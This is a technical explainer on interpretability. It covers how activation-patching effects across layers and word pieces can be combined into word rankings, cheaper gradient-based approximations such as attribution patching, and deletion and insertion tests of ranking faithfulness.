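| Word | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Sum | Maximum | Ranks | Rank sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 1, 3, 3 | 7 |
| good | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 2, 1, 1 | 4 |
| film | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3, 2, 2 | 7 |
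| the | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4, 4, 4 | 12 |

The sum and the maximum put "not" first. The rank sum puts "good" first and ties "not" with "film", because attention in the first transformer layer copied the negation to the marker at the start of the text, where later patches at "not" don't affect it. The marker isn't a word, so it doesn't appear in the ranking, and none of these rules credits its effect to "not".

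The rank sum gives every layer the same weight, and this equal weighting is enough to put "good" first. If, instead of using ranks, we divide each effect by its layer's total and add the results across layers, "good" still comes first with 1.37, followed by "not" with 0.95 and "film" with 0.68.

The plain sum ranks "not" first by only a small margin. If the pattern continued for one more layer, "good" would outrank "not" by 0.80 to 0.75. Over all 12 transformer layers of BERT, even "film" would outrank "not", by 1.30 to 1.20.

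The maximum would still put "not" first. But over all the layers of a decoder, it would put the last token at or near the top for every prompt, because the effect always ends up at that token.

### Adding layers counts the same information repeatedly

If the information at "good" stays there until layer 3 uses it, then patching at layer 0, 1 or 2 removes the same information and produces the same effect of 0.20. The sum of 0.60 counts that one effect three times. A word can therefore score higher than an equally influential one just because its information stays at its position for more layers.

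The twelve effects in the table add up to 1.60, although a probability can't change by more than 1. Such a sum can still rank the words, but it doesn't measure how much each word changed the output.

The same information can also count towards two different words. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* tested this with pairs of bar charts that differed in which data series each legend entry named, so the right answer differed. Restoring the states at the legend in the image recovered 0.97 of the original preference between the two answers in Qwen2.5-VL and 0.91 in InternVL3.5. The researchers then repeated this restoration, but at a deeper layer they reset the states at the series name in the question to their values for the altered chart. Recovery fell to 0.54 and 0.70. Resetting the states at the category name instead lowered recovery by at most 0.035.

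In Qwen2.5-VL, 44% of the legend's effect depended on later states at the series name, compared with 23% in InternVL3.5. Patching only the series name in the middle layers also restored some of the preference, so adding the scores of the legend and the series name would count this shared part twice. The overlap is probably smaller for most pairs of layers, because the researchers chose these layers for their large effects, using a separate set of questions.

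Summing scores over layers avoids double counting if each layer's score covers only what that layer adds. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method called ALTI-Logit that is based on this idea. Each addition that attention and the feed-forward networks make at a decoder's last position raises or lowers the predicted token's logit by a directly calculable amount. These amounts and the starting embedding's contribution sum to the logit.

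The attention part also splits into one amount per position. But a position in a middle layer already holds a mixture of words, so Ferrando and colleagues estimate each word's share of the mixture. In their illustration, two positions add 10 and 4 to the logit of "time". The word "upon" makes up half of the first state and a quarter of the second, so it gets

$$10 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 4 \times \tfrac{1}{4} = 6$$

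On grammar tests, ALTI-Logit ranked the word that determines the correct form higher than gradients or word removal did. Estimating the shares helped most when that word was far from the prediction.

These scores divide a total among the words and don't measure what would happen if a word were different. Calculating them also requires treating each layer as a linear mix of its inputs, and the amounts that the feed-forward networks add at the last position are not assigned to any word.

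*GlobEnc* (2022) also tracked how words mix from layer to layer in BERT. Its combined scores agreed with gradient scores better than single-layer scores did, especially for the deeper layers. The agreement stopped rising after a few layers, which suggests that later layers changed the order of the tokens only slightly. This gives some support to merging only the early layers, although gradient scores are themselves only estimates of influence.

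### What a rank sum discards

Ranks are useful for combining scores in different units, such as the two distances that Tian and colleagues used for rumours, but they ignore the size of the effects. At layer 0, "not" is ahead of "good" by 0.40, but a lead of 0.001 would also count as one place. A layer where all the differences are noise therefore has as much weight as one where a single word decides the label.

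The order of two words can also depend on which other words are in the list. "Not" and "film" tie at 7 in the example. Dropping "good" and ranking the remaining words again gives "film" 4 and "not" 5, although neither word's effects have changed. Removing common words before ranking could therefore reorder the rest.

Patching produces many scores of exactly zero, so ties are common. Some sorting functions keep tied items in their original order, which would give words near the start of the text better ranks just because of their position. Giving tied words the average of their ranks avoids this.

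### Patching several layers together

A joint patch is a single intervention that measures how the output changes when the rest of the model receives the other run's states at this position in every patched layer. Summing the layers' scores combines results from separate runs, and no single change to the model would produce that total.

A joint patch also differs from a patch at its first layer alone. After a single patch, the state at that position still takes in information from the other words in the run, which a joint patch would overwrite at each layer it covers.

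Patching a word at several layers at once, starting at layer 0, gives the same score as patching it at layer 0 alone if each word has its own corrupted run in which only that word changes. The layer-0 patch already turns the clean run into the corrupted run, so the later patches replace states with identical ones. In the example, the scores would be 0.60, 0.20, 0.10 and 0, with "not" ranked first. The joint score can differ from the layer-0 score only if the two runs differ in several words, and the table doesn't contain enough information to calculate it in that case.

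In experiments on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda restored the outputs of 3, 5 or 10 neighbouring feed-forward networks at the subject's last token. They compared the effect of restoring the outputs together with the sum of the effects of restoring each one alone. With noise as the corruption, the highest joint effect was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the highest sum for 3, 5 and 10 networks respectively. They suggest that the joint effect is larger because a joint patch keeps corrupted information out of the whole range of layers, and because several layers may together do something that none of them can do alone.

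For whole hidden states, by contrast, the sum should often be larger than the joint effect, because successive states share much of their content.

Zhang and Nanda advise patching single layers first and patching a range of layers only if the single-layer effects are small. The argument for a range is stronger when ranking words, because the ranking depends on each word's effect, regardless of which layer produces it.

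### Joint patching in image classifiers

The most thorough test of a ranking from joint patches used images. *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching* (Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) studied vision transformers, which cut an image into small square regions and treat them like tokens. Its method, CAAP, starts with a run on a blank white image. For each region, it copies in the states from the real image at every layer from the start to about two thirds of the depth (layer 16 of 24). The region's score is the probability the model then gives to the right class.

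Izadi and colleagues tested the rankings by deleting the top regions first and, separately, by revealing them first in a blurred image. In both tests they averaged the probability of the class over all steps. With a good ranking, this average is low for deletion and high for insertion, so the difference between the two should be large. These are the differences in percentage points on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs:

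| Model | CAAP | Best of nine other methods | Region pasted into a blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | 30.8 | 22.8 | 13.9 |
| CLIP-L | 41.5 | 31.0 | 31.5 |
| DINOv2-L | 37.0 | 28.5 | 29.6 |
| DeiT3-L | 33.3 | 35.8 | 31.2 |

CAAP beat all nine existing methods on three of the four models. The last column is the most relevant to word rankings, because pasting a region into a blank image is the same as patching it at layer 0 alone. CAAP did better on every model, but its lead ranged from 17 points on ViT-L to only 2 on DeiT3-L.

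Izadi and colleagues report lower figures for the pasted regions, from 10.6 to 22.2, but these don't match the insertion and deletion scores in the same table. The last column above uses the difference between those scores instead. If the insertion and deletion scores are correct, patching at layer 0 alone already beat the nine other methods on CLIP-L and DINOv2-L. Most of CAAP's remaining lead came from the deletion test. The insertion scores on CLIP-L, DINOv2-L and DeiT3-L were less than one point apart.

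Izadi and colleagues also varied the last layer of the patch. On all four models, the rankings were best when the patch ended at an intermediate layer. Patching only the first few layers mostly inserted simple visual features, which carry little information about the class, while extending the patch into the last layers made the ranking worse. They attribute this to regions of the same object exchanging information with each other first and taking in much of the background only later. The attention weights are consistent with this explanation, since the gap between attention within the object and attention to the rest of the image was widest in the middle layers.

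They ran this comparison on ImageNet too, so the choice of two thirds may have slightly improved CAAP's main results. But CAAP also came first on two other datasets, one of pets and one of food, and a close second on a set of difficult images.

Several features of CAAP may not carry over to text. It patches each image region together with its eight neighbours, and the version without neighbours did worst. Neighbouring regions usually show the same object, but neighbouring words can have opposite effects, so a patch that covered both "not" and "good" couldn't show which of them made a review negative. Text also has no obvious equivalent of a white image. The type of blank image made little difference to CAAP, but the choice between noise and other words can completely change a text result.

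CAAP also holds the states of all the blank regions fixed, so information from the patched region can reach the marker that determines the class, but it can't first pass through another region. For "not good", this would prevent "not" from affecting the label by changing the state at "good". The state that CAAP copies in for "good" would come from the full review, so it would already contain some of the negation. "Good" could then get credit for making the review negative, and "not" could get very little.

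### Searching for a set instead of adding scores

Every rule so far scores each word separately, which can miss words that matter only in combination. In *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for sets of attention heads or neurons with the largest joint effect. They first patched pairs of heads and pairs of feed-forward layers in GPT-2 small. The joint effect was larger than the sum of the separate effects for some pairs and smaller for others.

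They then compared three ways of choosing a set. The simplest takes the parts with the largest individual effects. A greedy search repeatedly adds the part that most increases the joint effect. Their own method gives every part a number between 0 (keep its value) and 1 (take the value from the other run), and adjusts all the numbers at once by gradient descent. A penalty pushes the numbers towards 0 or 1 and gradually removes parts from the set.

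On sentences that test whether GPT-2 medium associates jobs with a gender, the best tenth of the 384 heads had these effects on the model's preference between two endings:

| Method | Joint effect | Running time in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Largest individual effects | 0.191 | 2.8 |
| Greedy search | 0.208 | 357 |
| Gradient search | 0.203 | 1.6 |

The gap was small here but much larger in a Llama model with one billion parameters. Adding more heads in order of their individual effects lowered the joint effect from 0.450 with 10% of the heads to 0.366 with 40%. The gradient search started lower, at 0.366, but reached 2.449. So adding a part that has a strong effect on its own can weaken the joint effect of a set.

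The same problem arises when searching for sets of words, which Yan and colleagues didn't do. In the earlier review with an "awful" plot, "terrible" acting and a "slow" ending, the two adjectives with the highest necessity scores were "slow" and "awful". Replacing both leaves only "terrible" and lowers the probability of "negative" by 0.20. Replacing "awful" and "terrible" lowers it by 0.75. A greedy search would also miss the second pair, because it would choose "slow" first and then "awful".

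For a short text, one can try every pair of words. A 25-word tweet has 300 pairs and 2,300 sets of three, and each pair or set takes one run. A 500-word article has 124,750 pairs, so a gradient search becomes more attractive.

However, the result would be a set, not a ranking. "Slow" is the best single word in the review but isn't in the best pair, so no ranking could put the best word first and also have the best pair in the first two places.

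### Keeping only the best layer

Researchers can keep the layers separate and use annotations to choose between them, as Mehryary, Nastou and colleagues (2024) did in *STRING-ing together protein complexes*, a study of biology papers. They trained a 24-layer encoder to recognise when a text says that two proteins bind to each other. They also wanted to highlight the word that expresses this, such as "bind" or "interaction", which biologists call the trigger word.

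One study scored the tokens at the embedding layer and at each of the 24 other layers, and took the top token from each. It used layer integrated gradients, which applies Integrated Gradients to the hidden states of one layer, instead of patching.

This gave 25 answers for every pair of proteins, which Mehryary and colleagues never combined. They compared each layer's answers with an expert's annotations and kept the best layer. These are the F1 scores on the 284 pairs that they used for choosing the method, averaged over four ways of matching, from an exact match to matching only one end of the phrase:

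| Method | Without filtering rules | With filtering rules |
|---|---|---|
| Best single layer | 51.2 (layer 9) | 77.3 (layer 14) |
| SHAP (better of two versions) | 57.3 | 68.7 |
| List of known trigger words | 55.6 | not tested |

Without the rules that removed irrelevant tokens before the choice, even the best layer did worse than both SHAP and a list of known trigger words, though the list had an advantage because it came from the same annotated texts. With the rules, layer 14 was clearly the best method. The rules added 26 points and changed which layer came first, so the result doesn't show that layer 14 is generally the right choice.

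The method still worked fairly well on 275 new pairs. When Mehryary and colleagues counted any overlap with one valid trigger as correct, F1 was 89.1 on the pairs used to choose the method and 85.9 on the new ones. When several tokens were valid triggers, the method picked a hyphen or a slash in 35 cases, as in "CD40-TRAF2 interaction", and the word "complex" in only five. This might mean that the relevant information had gathered at the punctuation between the two names, but the study didn't test that.

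This approach needs annotated examples, and it selects the layer whose top token people find most plausible, though the model may have relied on other words. Mehryary and colleagues also didn't check whether a vote among the 25 layers would have beaten the best single layer.

### From word pieces to words

A ranking of words also needs one score for each word that the tokenizer has cut into pieces. The cleanest solution is to patch all the pieces together, which is again a single intervention. If only separate scores are available, one can take their sum, mean or maximum, and the choice can change the order. Suppose the pieces of "unbelievably" ("un", "believ" and "ably") have effects of 0.10, 0.08 and 0.06, while "dull" is one token with an effect of 0.15:

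| Word | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| unbelievably | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| dull | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Summing a word's token scores favours long words because they have more scores to add. Summing makes most sense for methods whose scores are shares of a total. For example, the token scores in *DePass* (2025) add up exactly to the output's logit, so the scores of "Catal" and "onia" can be added to score "Catalonia". Patching effects don't add up in this way, and the pieces of a word often interact.

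*Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models* (2025) averages the scores of a word's pieces, so that the word's importance doesn't depend on how many pieces it has. But the mean can underrate a long word if one piece carries all the information. If "unbelievably" were split into three pieces and only the last had an effect, of 0.30, the mean would be 0.10. This is a real risk above the first few layers, because information about a split word tends to gather in its last piece.

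The maximum handles that case well. *Learning to Explain* (2026) uses it to compare token scores with words that people had marked. When the scores are noisy, the maximum still favours long words somewhat, because a word with three pieces has three chances of a high value. If the true effects were zero and the errors were normally distributed, the highest of three scores would be 0.85 standard deviations above zero on average.

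The choice may matter less for averages over many texts. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024) combined token scores into scores for whole examples in a prompt and found the same overall trends whether it used the sum or the maximum. This is weak evidence for single words, which have far fewer tokens than whole examples and differ more in relative length.

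With a rank sum, the pieces of each word should be merged at each layer before ranking. Adding the ranks of separate pieces would penalise words with more pieces, because the lowest total ranks highest. A word whose three pieces ranked first, second and third would total 6 and rank below a one-token word in fourth place.

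## Can cheaper methods reproduce the ranking?

Ranking the words of a 100-token text at every layer of a 32-layer model takes 3,200 runs for one output if each hidden state gets its own patched run. The embedding layer adds 100 more. At that rate, 1,000 prompts would take over three million runs.

A program can avoid much of this work by reusing stored states that a patch doesn't affect. A patch at layer 20, for example, doesn't affect layers 1 to 19 or, in a decoder, any earlier positions. Reusing those states leaves about a quarter of the computation on average, or roughly 800 full runs.

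Many rankings can be computed by patching directly, without a shortcut. Layer 0 takes only 100 runs for this text, and short texts such as tweets need few runs even at several layers. Compute becomes an obstacle with long texts, many prompts or smaller parts of the network, such as single neurons. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) counted 2.7 billion neurons to patch for a prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters.

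### Attribution patching

Attribution patching estimates all these effects from three passes through the model. Suppose a patch replaces the clean state $h$ with the corrupted state $\tilde h$, and everything before it stays the same. The output score $s$ is then a function of this one state, and a Taylor expansion gives

$$s(\tilde h) = s(h) + g \cdot (\tilde h - h) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\tilde h - h)^{\top} H\, (\tilde h - h) + \ldots$$

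The gradient $g$ is how fast the score changes as each number in the state changes, and $H$ holds the second derivatives, which describe how the gradient itself changes. Dropping everything after the gradient term gives an estimate of the necessity score:

$$N(i,\ell) = s(h) - s(\tilde h) \approx (h_i^{\ell} - \tilde h_i^{\ell}) \cdot g_i^{\ell}$$

If a state has only two numbers, (0.5, 1.0) in the clean run and (0.1, 1.4) in the corrupted run, and the gradient is (2, −0.5), then the estimated effect is 0.4 × 2 + (−0.4) × (−0.5) = 1.0. The sufficiency score uses the same formula, but with the gradient from the corrupted run.

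Two forward passes compute the clean and corrupted states, and one backward pass computes the gradients for every position and layer. Nanda counts a backward pass as two forward passes, so the total is about four forward passes. For the 3,200 states above, that is 1/800 of the compute needed to run every patch in full. He estimates a 30,000-fold reduction for every attention head at every position in GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt.

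At the embedding layer, the position vectors cancel and the estimate becomes

$$N(i,0) \approx \big(e(x_i) - e(x'_i)\big) \cdot g_i^{0}$$

At layer 0, attribution patching multiplies the gradient by the difference between two word embeddings. If the replacement embedding is a vector of zeros, the formula becomes "input times gradient", an older attribution method. Attribution patching at this layer is therefore an ordinary gradient method that uses a particular word as the point of comparison and estimates the effect of replacing the original word with it.

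Like a real patch, the estimate gives zero for a state that is the same in both runs. But it can't detect interactions between words, because the estimated effect of patching two words in the same layer is always the sum of their separate estimates.

### Where the estimate fails

A gradient only describes the score close to the starting point, and replacing a hidden state can be a big step. Attention gives a simple example. If a patch changes only one key, Kramár and colleagues point out, the attention weight on that position follows an S-shaped curve:

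$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}$$

Here $m$ measures how strongly the query matches this key compared with all the others. Suppose an attention head puts nearly all its weight on "not", with $m = 6$, and the patch lowers $m$ to −2. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a change of −0.878. But the curve is almost flat at $m = 6$, with a slope of 0.0025, so the estimated change is only −8 × 0.0025 = −0.020. The estimate is much more accurate here when it starts from the corrupted side, where the slope at $m = -2$ is 0.105 and the estimated change in reverse is 0.84.

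A word that a head attends to very strongly can therefore look unimportant when the gradient comes from the clean run. The estimate still captures some of the word's effect, because the patch also changes the word's value vector, and the head's output depends linearly on that vector.

Estimates can also fail when two effects nearly cancel. If a state raises the score by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through later layers, its true effect is 0.10. Overestimating the reduction by 11% makes the total estimate almost zero.

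The strongest evidence against using attribution patching to rank words comes from Nanda's own tests on GPT-2 small, with the prompts about John and Mary at the store. The method approximated activation patching well for the outputs of attention heads and of most layers, but poorly for whole hidden states, which are what a word ranking patches. Nanda expected this, since the method assumes a small change and replacing the whole state is the largest change possible at that position. He still found the overall pattern across positions and layers roughly recognisable. Most later tests have used attention heads or neurons, so their results may understate the error for word rankings.

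### Repairing the estimate

Kramár and colleagues changed the method in two ways and called the result AtP\*. One change is that when they patch a query or key, they recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the computation after that. In the example above, this would give the correct change of −0.878 in the attention weight. Doing this for all queries and keys together takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

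To deal with cancellation, they repeat the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. If a layer produced the −0.90 in the earlier example, blocking the gradient through it leaves the +1.00. This requires one extra backward pass per layer and loses the effect's sign.

In Pythia-12B, a 12-billion-parameter decoder, both changes reduced the number of important parts that the estimate missed. Most of the improvement came from recomputing the attention weights. But that fix applies to individual queries and keys, while a patched hidden state feeds into the queries, keys and values of many heads at once.

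Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, instead keep the second-order term of the Taylor expansion. To compute it, they need only the product of $H$ with the change in the state, which a second backward pass gives without building the full matrix, which would be enormous. If the change is too large for one correction, they split it into several equal steps and recompute the gradient and the correction at each one.

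Applying their method to the attention example shows why the steps matter:

| Method | Change in the attention weight |
|---|---|
| Gradient only | −0.020 |
| With second-order correction | −0.098 |
| With correction, in four steps | −0.949 |
| True change | −0.878 |

Zhang and Wang tested the correction mainly on attention heads. They took the five heads with the largest true effects and measured the average error as a percentage of the range of true effects:

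| Model and task | Gradient only | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Pythia 410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |

The correction worked very well for names in GPT-2 and Llama but left most of the error on facts. In Pythia, a single correction overshot and more than doubled the error.

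A ranking can be correct even when the estimates behind it have large errors. For facts in Gemma 2 2B, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the estimated and true effects of all heads was 0.72 despite the 52% error. In Pythia 410M it was only 0.35. The correction improved these correlations slightly at most, but it brought some individual heads closer to their true rank. For example, one GPT-2 head that detects repeated names has the seventh-largest true effect. The gradient alone ranked it 27th, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

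Their analysis also explains why repairs close to the patched part aren't enough. The curvature from the rest of the network was 2 to 66 times larger than the curvature at the patched neuron, and the two were almost uncorrelated.

But the correction seems to take too much compute for ranking words. Each head needs its own second-order term, so Zhang and Wang count two backward passes per head and prompt. Patching the head directly takes one forward pass and gives the exact answer. Zhang and Wang also propose a reliability score that flags which estimates need correcting, but the score contains the same second-order term, so computing it for every state takes most of the compute needed to correct every state. The savings they report are mainly relative to Integrated Gradients, which would take about 25 days per task on one graphics processor for the larger models, compared with 2.4 to 28.7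 hours for one correction.

### Patching only the best candidates

Kramár and colleagues recommend a simpler fix, which is to estimate every effect and then patch the states with the largest estimates. For the 100-token text, checking the top 100 states would take about 104 forward passes instead of 3,200. This removes states with large estimates but small effects from the ranking, but a state with a large effect and a tiny estimate never gets checked. Kramár and colleagues therefore patch random groups of the remaining states to find out how much they might have missed.

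Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that many estimates for the same prompt are wrong in the same direction. So they patch a small sample of neurons exactly, take the median error and add it to all the estimates they haven't checked. On Gemma 2 9B, with 256 exact patches per layer, this reduced the error by 17 to 26% compared with spending the same time only on checking the largest estimates.

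Adding the same number to every unchecked estimate wouldn't help much with a ranking, because it leaves their order unchanged. It can only move them relative to the states that were patched exactly.

Their second method learns a separate correction for each attention head from earlier prompts. It reduced the error in average effects on factual prompts by 75 to 79%. The attention heads are the same in every prompt, but the fifth word of one text doesn't correspond to the fifth word of another, so this method would make sense for word rankings only with prompts built from a fixed template.

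### Two robot models, two different answers

Agreement with real patching can vary greatly between models. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) studied GR00T N1.7 and π0.5, two models that control robots using camera images and a written instruction. They altered the instructions by replacing words with synonyms or more general terms, reversing directions such as "left" and "right", naming an object that wasn't there, or deleting the whole text. They patched the attention output in selected layers of the part that generates movements. As the score, they used the model's error in predicting the movement recorded in a demonstration.

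| Model | Rank correlation (Spearman) | Linear correlation (Pearson) |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 0.972 | 0.946 |
| π0.5 | 0.097 | 0.089 |
| π0.5 without reversed directions | 0.251 | 0.097 |

The estimates ranked the effects in almost the same order as real patching for GR00T, but they were nearly useless for π0.5. The most striking errors came from instructions with reversed directions. In four layers, attribution patching estimated their effect as close to zero or slightly positive, while real patching showed it was strongly negative. But leaving these instructions out raised the rank correlation only to 0.251, so they don't explain the whole failure.

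Both correlations compare layers and types of alteration, not words, so even the 0.972 doesn't show that attribution patching would rank the words of one instruction correctly. Wulff and Cangelosi don't know why the models gave different results, because the models' designs differ in more than one way. It seems safest to run some real patches on any new model before trusting the estimates.

### Sensitivity without a replacement word

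Jacobian Scopes drop the replacement word altogether. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, measure how much a tiny change in a token's embedding $x_t$ could move the final hidden state $y$ in a chosen direction $v$:

$$\text{Influence}_t = \left\lVert v^{\top} \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_t} \right\rVert$$

They offer three choices of direction. The first tracks the logit of a particular next token, the second is the direction in which a small move changes the whole output distribution most, and the third tracks how confident the model is. Each requires one backward pass for all the input tokens. In one example, the backward pass took 0.027 seconds, compared with 0.069 seconds for the forward pass.

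When $v$ tracks a logit, the influence is the length of the same gradient $g$ that attribution patching uses at layer 0. The two scores are closely related:

$$\text{attribution patching: } \lVert g \rVert\, \lVert e - e' \rVert \cos\theta \qquad\quad \text{Jacobian Scope: } \lVert g \rVert$$

$\theta$ is the angle between the gradient and the difference of the two embeddings. If the model treats "dog" and "puppy" alike, that difference may be almost at right angles to the gradient. Attribution patching then gives "dog" a score near zero for this swap, while the Jacobian Scope can still be large because some other change to the embedding would affect the output. The Jacobian Scope has no sign, and it measures local sensitivity rather than estimating the effect of a particular intervention.

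Liu and colleagues tested the scores by blanking out the top 5, 10 and 20% of tokens and recording how far the log probability of the right next word fell. They used six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters and two datasets, stories and translations from German. The best Scope significantly beat the best older gradient method in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, often by a small margin. For stories in the smallest Llama model, the best Scopes scored −1.32, input times gradient −1.28 and random choice −0.26, where lower is better. Liu and colleagues didn't compare their token rankings with one from activation patching, so these results don't show whether the two methods would agree.

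### Following a long chain of reasoning

Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before their answer, and the answer depends most directly on those tokens. In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that a standard attribution method gave about 80% of the credit to the model's reasoning, rising to over 90% as the reasoning got longer. The share of important prompt tokens that reached the top tenth of the ranking fell from 26% to below 10%.

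Their method, FlashTrace, traces the credit back to the prompt in two passes. At each layer, it compares a target state $y$ with the contribution $z$ that it received from some token:

$$\text{score} = \max\big(0,\ \lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert y - z \rVert_1\big)$$

The norm adds the absolute values of the numbers in a vector. If $y = (3, 1)$ and $z = (2, 0)$, subtracting $z$ from $y$ reduces the norm from 4 to 2, so the score is 2. FlashTrace sums the states of a whole stretch of text before making this comparison, so it doesn't have to repeat the calculation for every token of the answer.

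The first pass starts from the answer, and the second starts from the reasoning tokens, weighted by the credit they got in the first. Suppose the first pass gives the reasoning 90% of the credit and one prompt word 2%. If the second pass gives that word 30%, its final score is 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.29.

For 5,000 generated tokens, FlashTrace took under 20 seconds and the fastest alternative took over 38 minutes. The tests used Qwen3 8B and texts in which the important tokens were known. In one task that required the model to follow a chain of variable assignments, FlashTrace placed 70% of those tokens in the top tenth of its ranking, compared with 21% for the best other method. Its lead was much smaller at finding facts hidden in a long text, and it narrowly lost in two of the six settings. In one of two deletion tests on mathematics problems, it did only slightly better than the best alternative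 (0.348 against 0.354, where lower is better).

Pan and colleagues state that the score measures how much of a token's information reaches the output, not a direct causal effect. The score isn't a gradient, so it doesn't measure local sensitivity either. Scores can't be negative, so a word that is evidence against the answer can still rank near the top.

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) returns to estimating the effect of an intervention, in this case how much the log probability of a fixed response would change if tokens in the context were masked. It scores each token by multiplying the change in its embedding by a slope passed backwards through the network. This calculation has the same form as attribution patching at layer 0. Unlike FlashTrace's scores, these can be positive or negative. In tests of finding facts hidden in a long text, DeltaTrace recovered 6 to 24 percentage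 points more of the relevant tokens than FlashTrace.

### Training a model to predict its own patching results

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained language models to answer questions about interventions on Qwen3 8B. For patching, they paired factual prompts such as "Paris is the capital of" with matching prompts, such as one about Rome. They divided the layers into four blocks and, at one position, replaced the states in all the layers of a block with the average state from the matching prompt. The trained model received this average state as an extra input token and had to predict whether the answer would change, and to what.

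They also tested removing part of the input. Qwen read a multiple-choice question with a hint such as "Hint: A", and the trained model had to predict how the answer would change without the hint. These are the percentages of completely correct predictions:

| Model making the predictions | Patching | Removing the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, trained | 64.0 | 83.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 54.1 | 58.1 |
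| Qwen3 8B, untrained | 5.0 | 8.9 |

Li and colleagues take Qwen's lead over Llama as evidence that a model has an advantage in explaining itself. Unlike a gradient, the predictions are about the result of an actual intervention. But they are wrong for more than a third of the patches and give no effect size, so they can only sort words into those that change the answer and those that don't. The hint test removed one hint and did not rank all the words of a question.

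The trained model also has to run at least once for each question, while a real patch takes only one run of a model of the same size. For short factual prompts, patching would take less compute. Li and colleagues warn that people must check such explanations with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

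## How can a ranking be tested against the model's behaviour?

If a ranking is faithful, removing its top words should change the model's output a lot, and keeping only those words should change it little. Researchers can run both tests on any ranking, whether it came from patching, gradients or random ordering.

### Removing the top words or keeping only them

The usual measures, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, come from *ERASER* (2019), a collection of seven datasets in which annotators marked the words that support each label. If $R$ is the set of top-ranked words and $p$ is the probability of the model's original answer, they are

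$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus R) \qquad\quad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(R)$$

where $x \setminus R$ is the text without those words. A faithful ranking has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. This sufficiency is a loss, unlike the patching score of the same name, where a high value means that a word matters. Some papers also reverse the direction. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026), high sufficiency and low comprehensiveness are good, because both scores measure how much of the original output survives.

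Both measures depend on how many words $R$ contains. Deletion and insertion tests, which Izadi and colleagues used for images, remove or add the words one at a time from the top of the list and average the probability over the steps, so there is no need to choose a number.

Take the invented film review from earlier, "A dull, lifeless film. Read more", and the classifier that had learned to treat "Read more" as a sign of a negative review. Suppose "A" and "film" always stay in the text. The other four words could give these results:

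| Test | Order of the words | Probability of "negative" at each step | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Read, more, dull, lifeless | 0.95, 0.50, 0.35, 0.28, 0.20 | 0.46 |
| Deletion | dull, lifeless, Read, more | 0.95, 0.95, 0.94, 0.45, 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Insertion | Read, more, dull, lifeless | 0.20, 0.40, 0.94, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Insertion | dull, lifeless, Read, more | 0.20, 0.27, 0.35, 0.45, 0.95 | 0.44 |

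The list that starts with "Read" does better on both tests, with a lower mean for deletion and a higher mean for insertion. For its top two words, comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.35 = 0.60 and sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.94 = 0.01. For "dull" and "lifeless", comprehensiveness is 0.01 and sufficiency is 0.60.

With long prompts, a test can remove whole sentences instead of words. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) overwrites sentences with end-of-text markers in order of their scores. Such a test can't detect errors in how the words within a sentence are ranked.

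### Why a ranking can pass its own test

If a ranking comes from patching at layer 0 with mask tokens as the replacement, a test that also replaces words with mask tokens repeats the measurement that produced the ranking. The comprehensiveness of the top word is then exactly its necessity score, so no other ranking can do better on the first word, whatever the model has learned.

In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) discuss Value Zeroing, which ranks tokens by the effect of zeroing their representations. They argue that it should in theory be unbeatable on deletion and insertion tests that measure the change in probability. Strictly, that holds only for the first word, because words can interact once several are missing.

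In their own deletion test, they removed 5% of the tokens at a time and measured how readily the label flipped. Averaged over three classification datasets, Value Zeroing scored highest for Llama 3.1 8B. For Mistral 7B, the last layer's attention weights scored higher than Value Zeroing (0.302 against 0.283), which is surprising because raw attention did poorly in most earlier comparisons.

The simplest protection is to test the ranking with a different replacement from the one that produced it. For example, a ranking made by swapping in other words could be tested by deleting words, and one made with noise could be tested with swaps.

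### Removed words and unnatural texts

A ranking can be right even if removing the top-ranked words changes the output only slightly. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* tested methods on Wikipedia biographies and found that removing the selected sentences had a limited effect, because a model can write plausible text from memory. The model may still have used those sentences when they were present.

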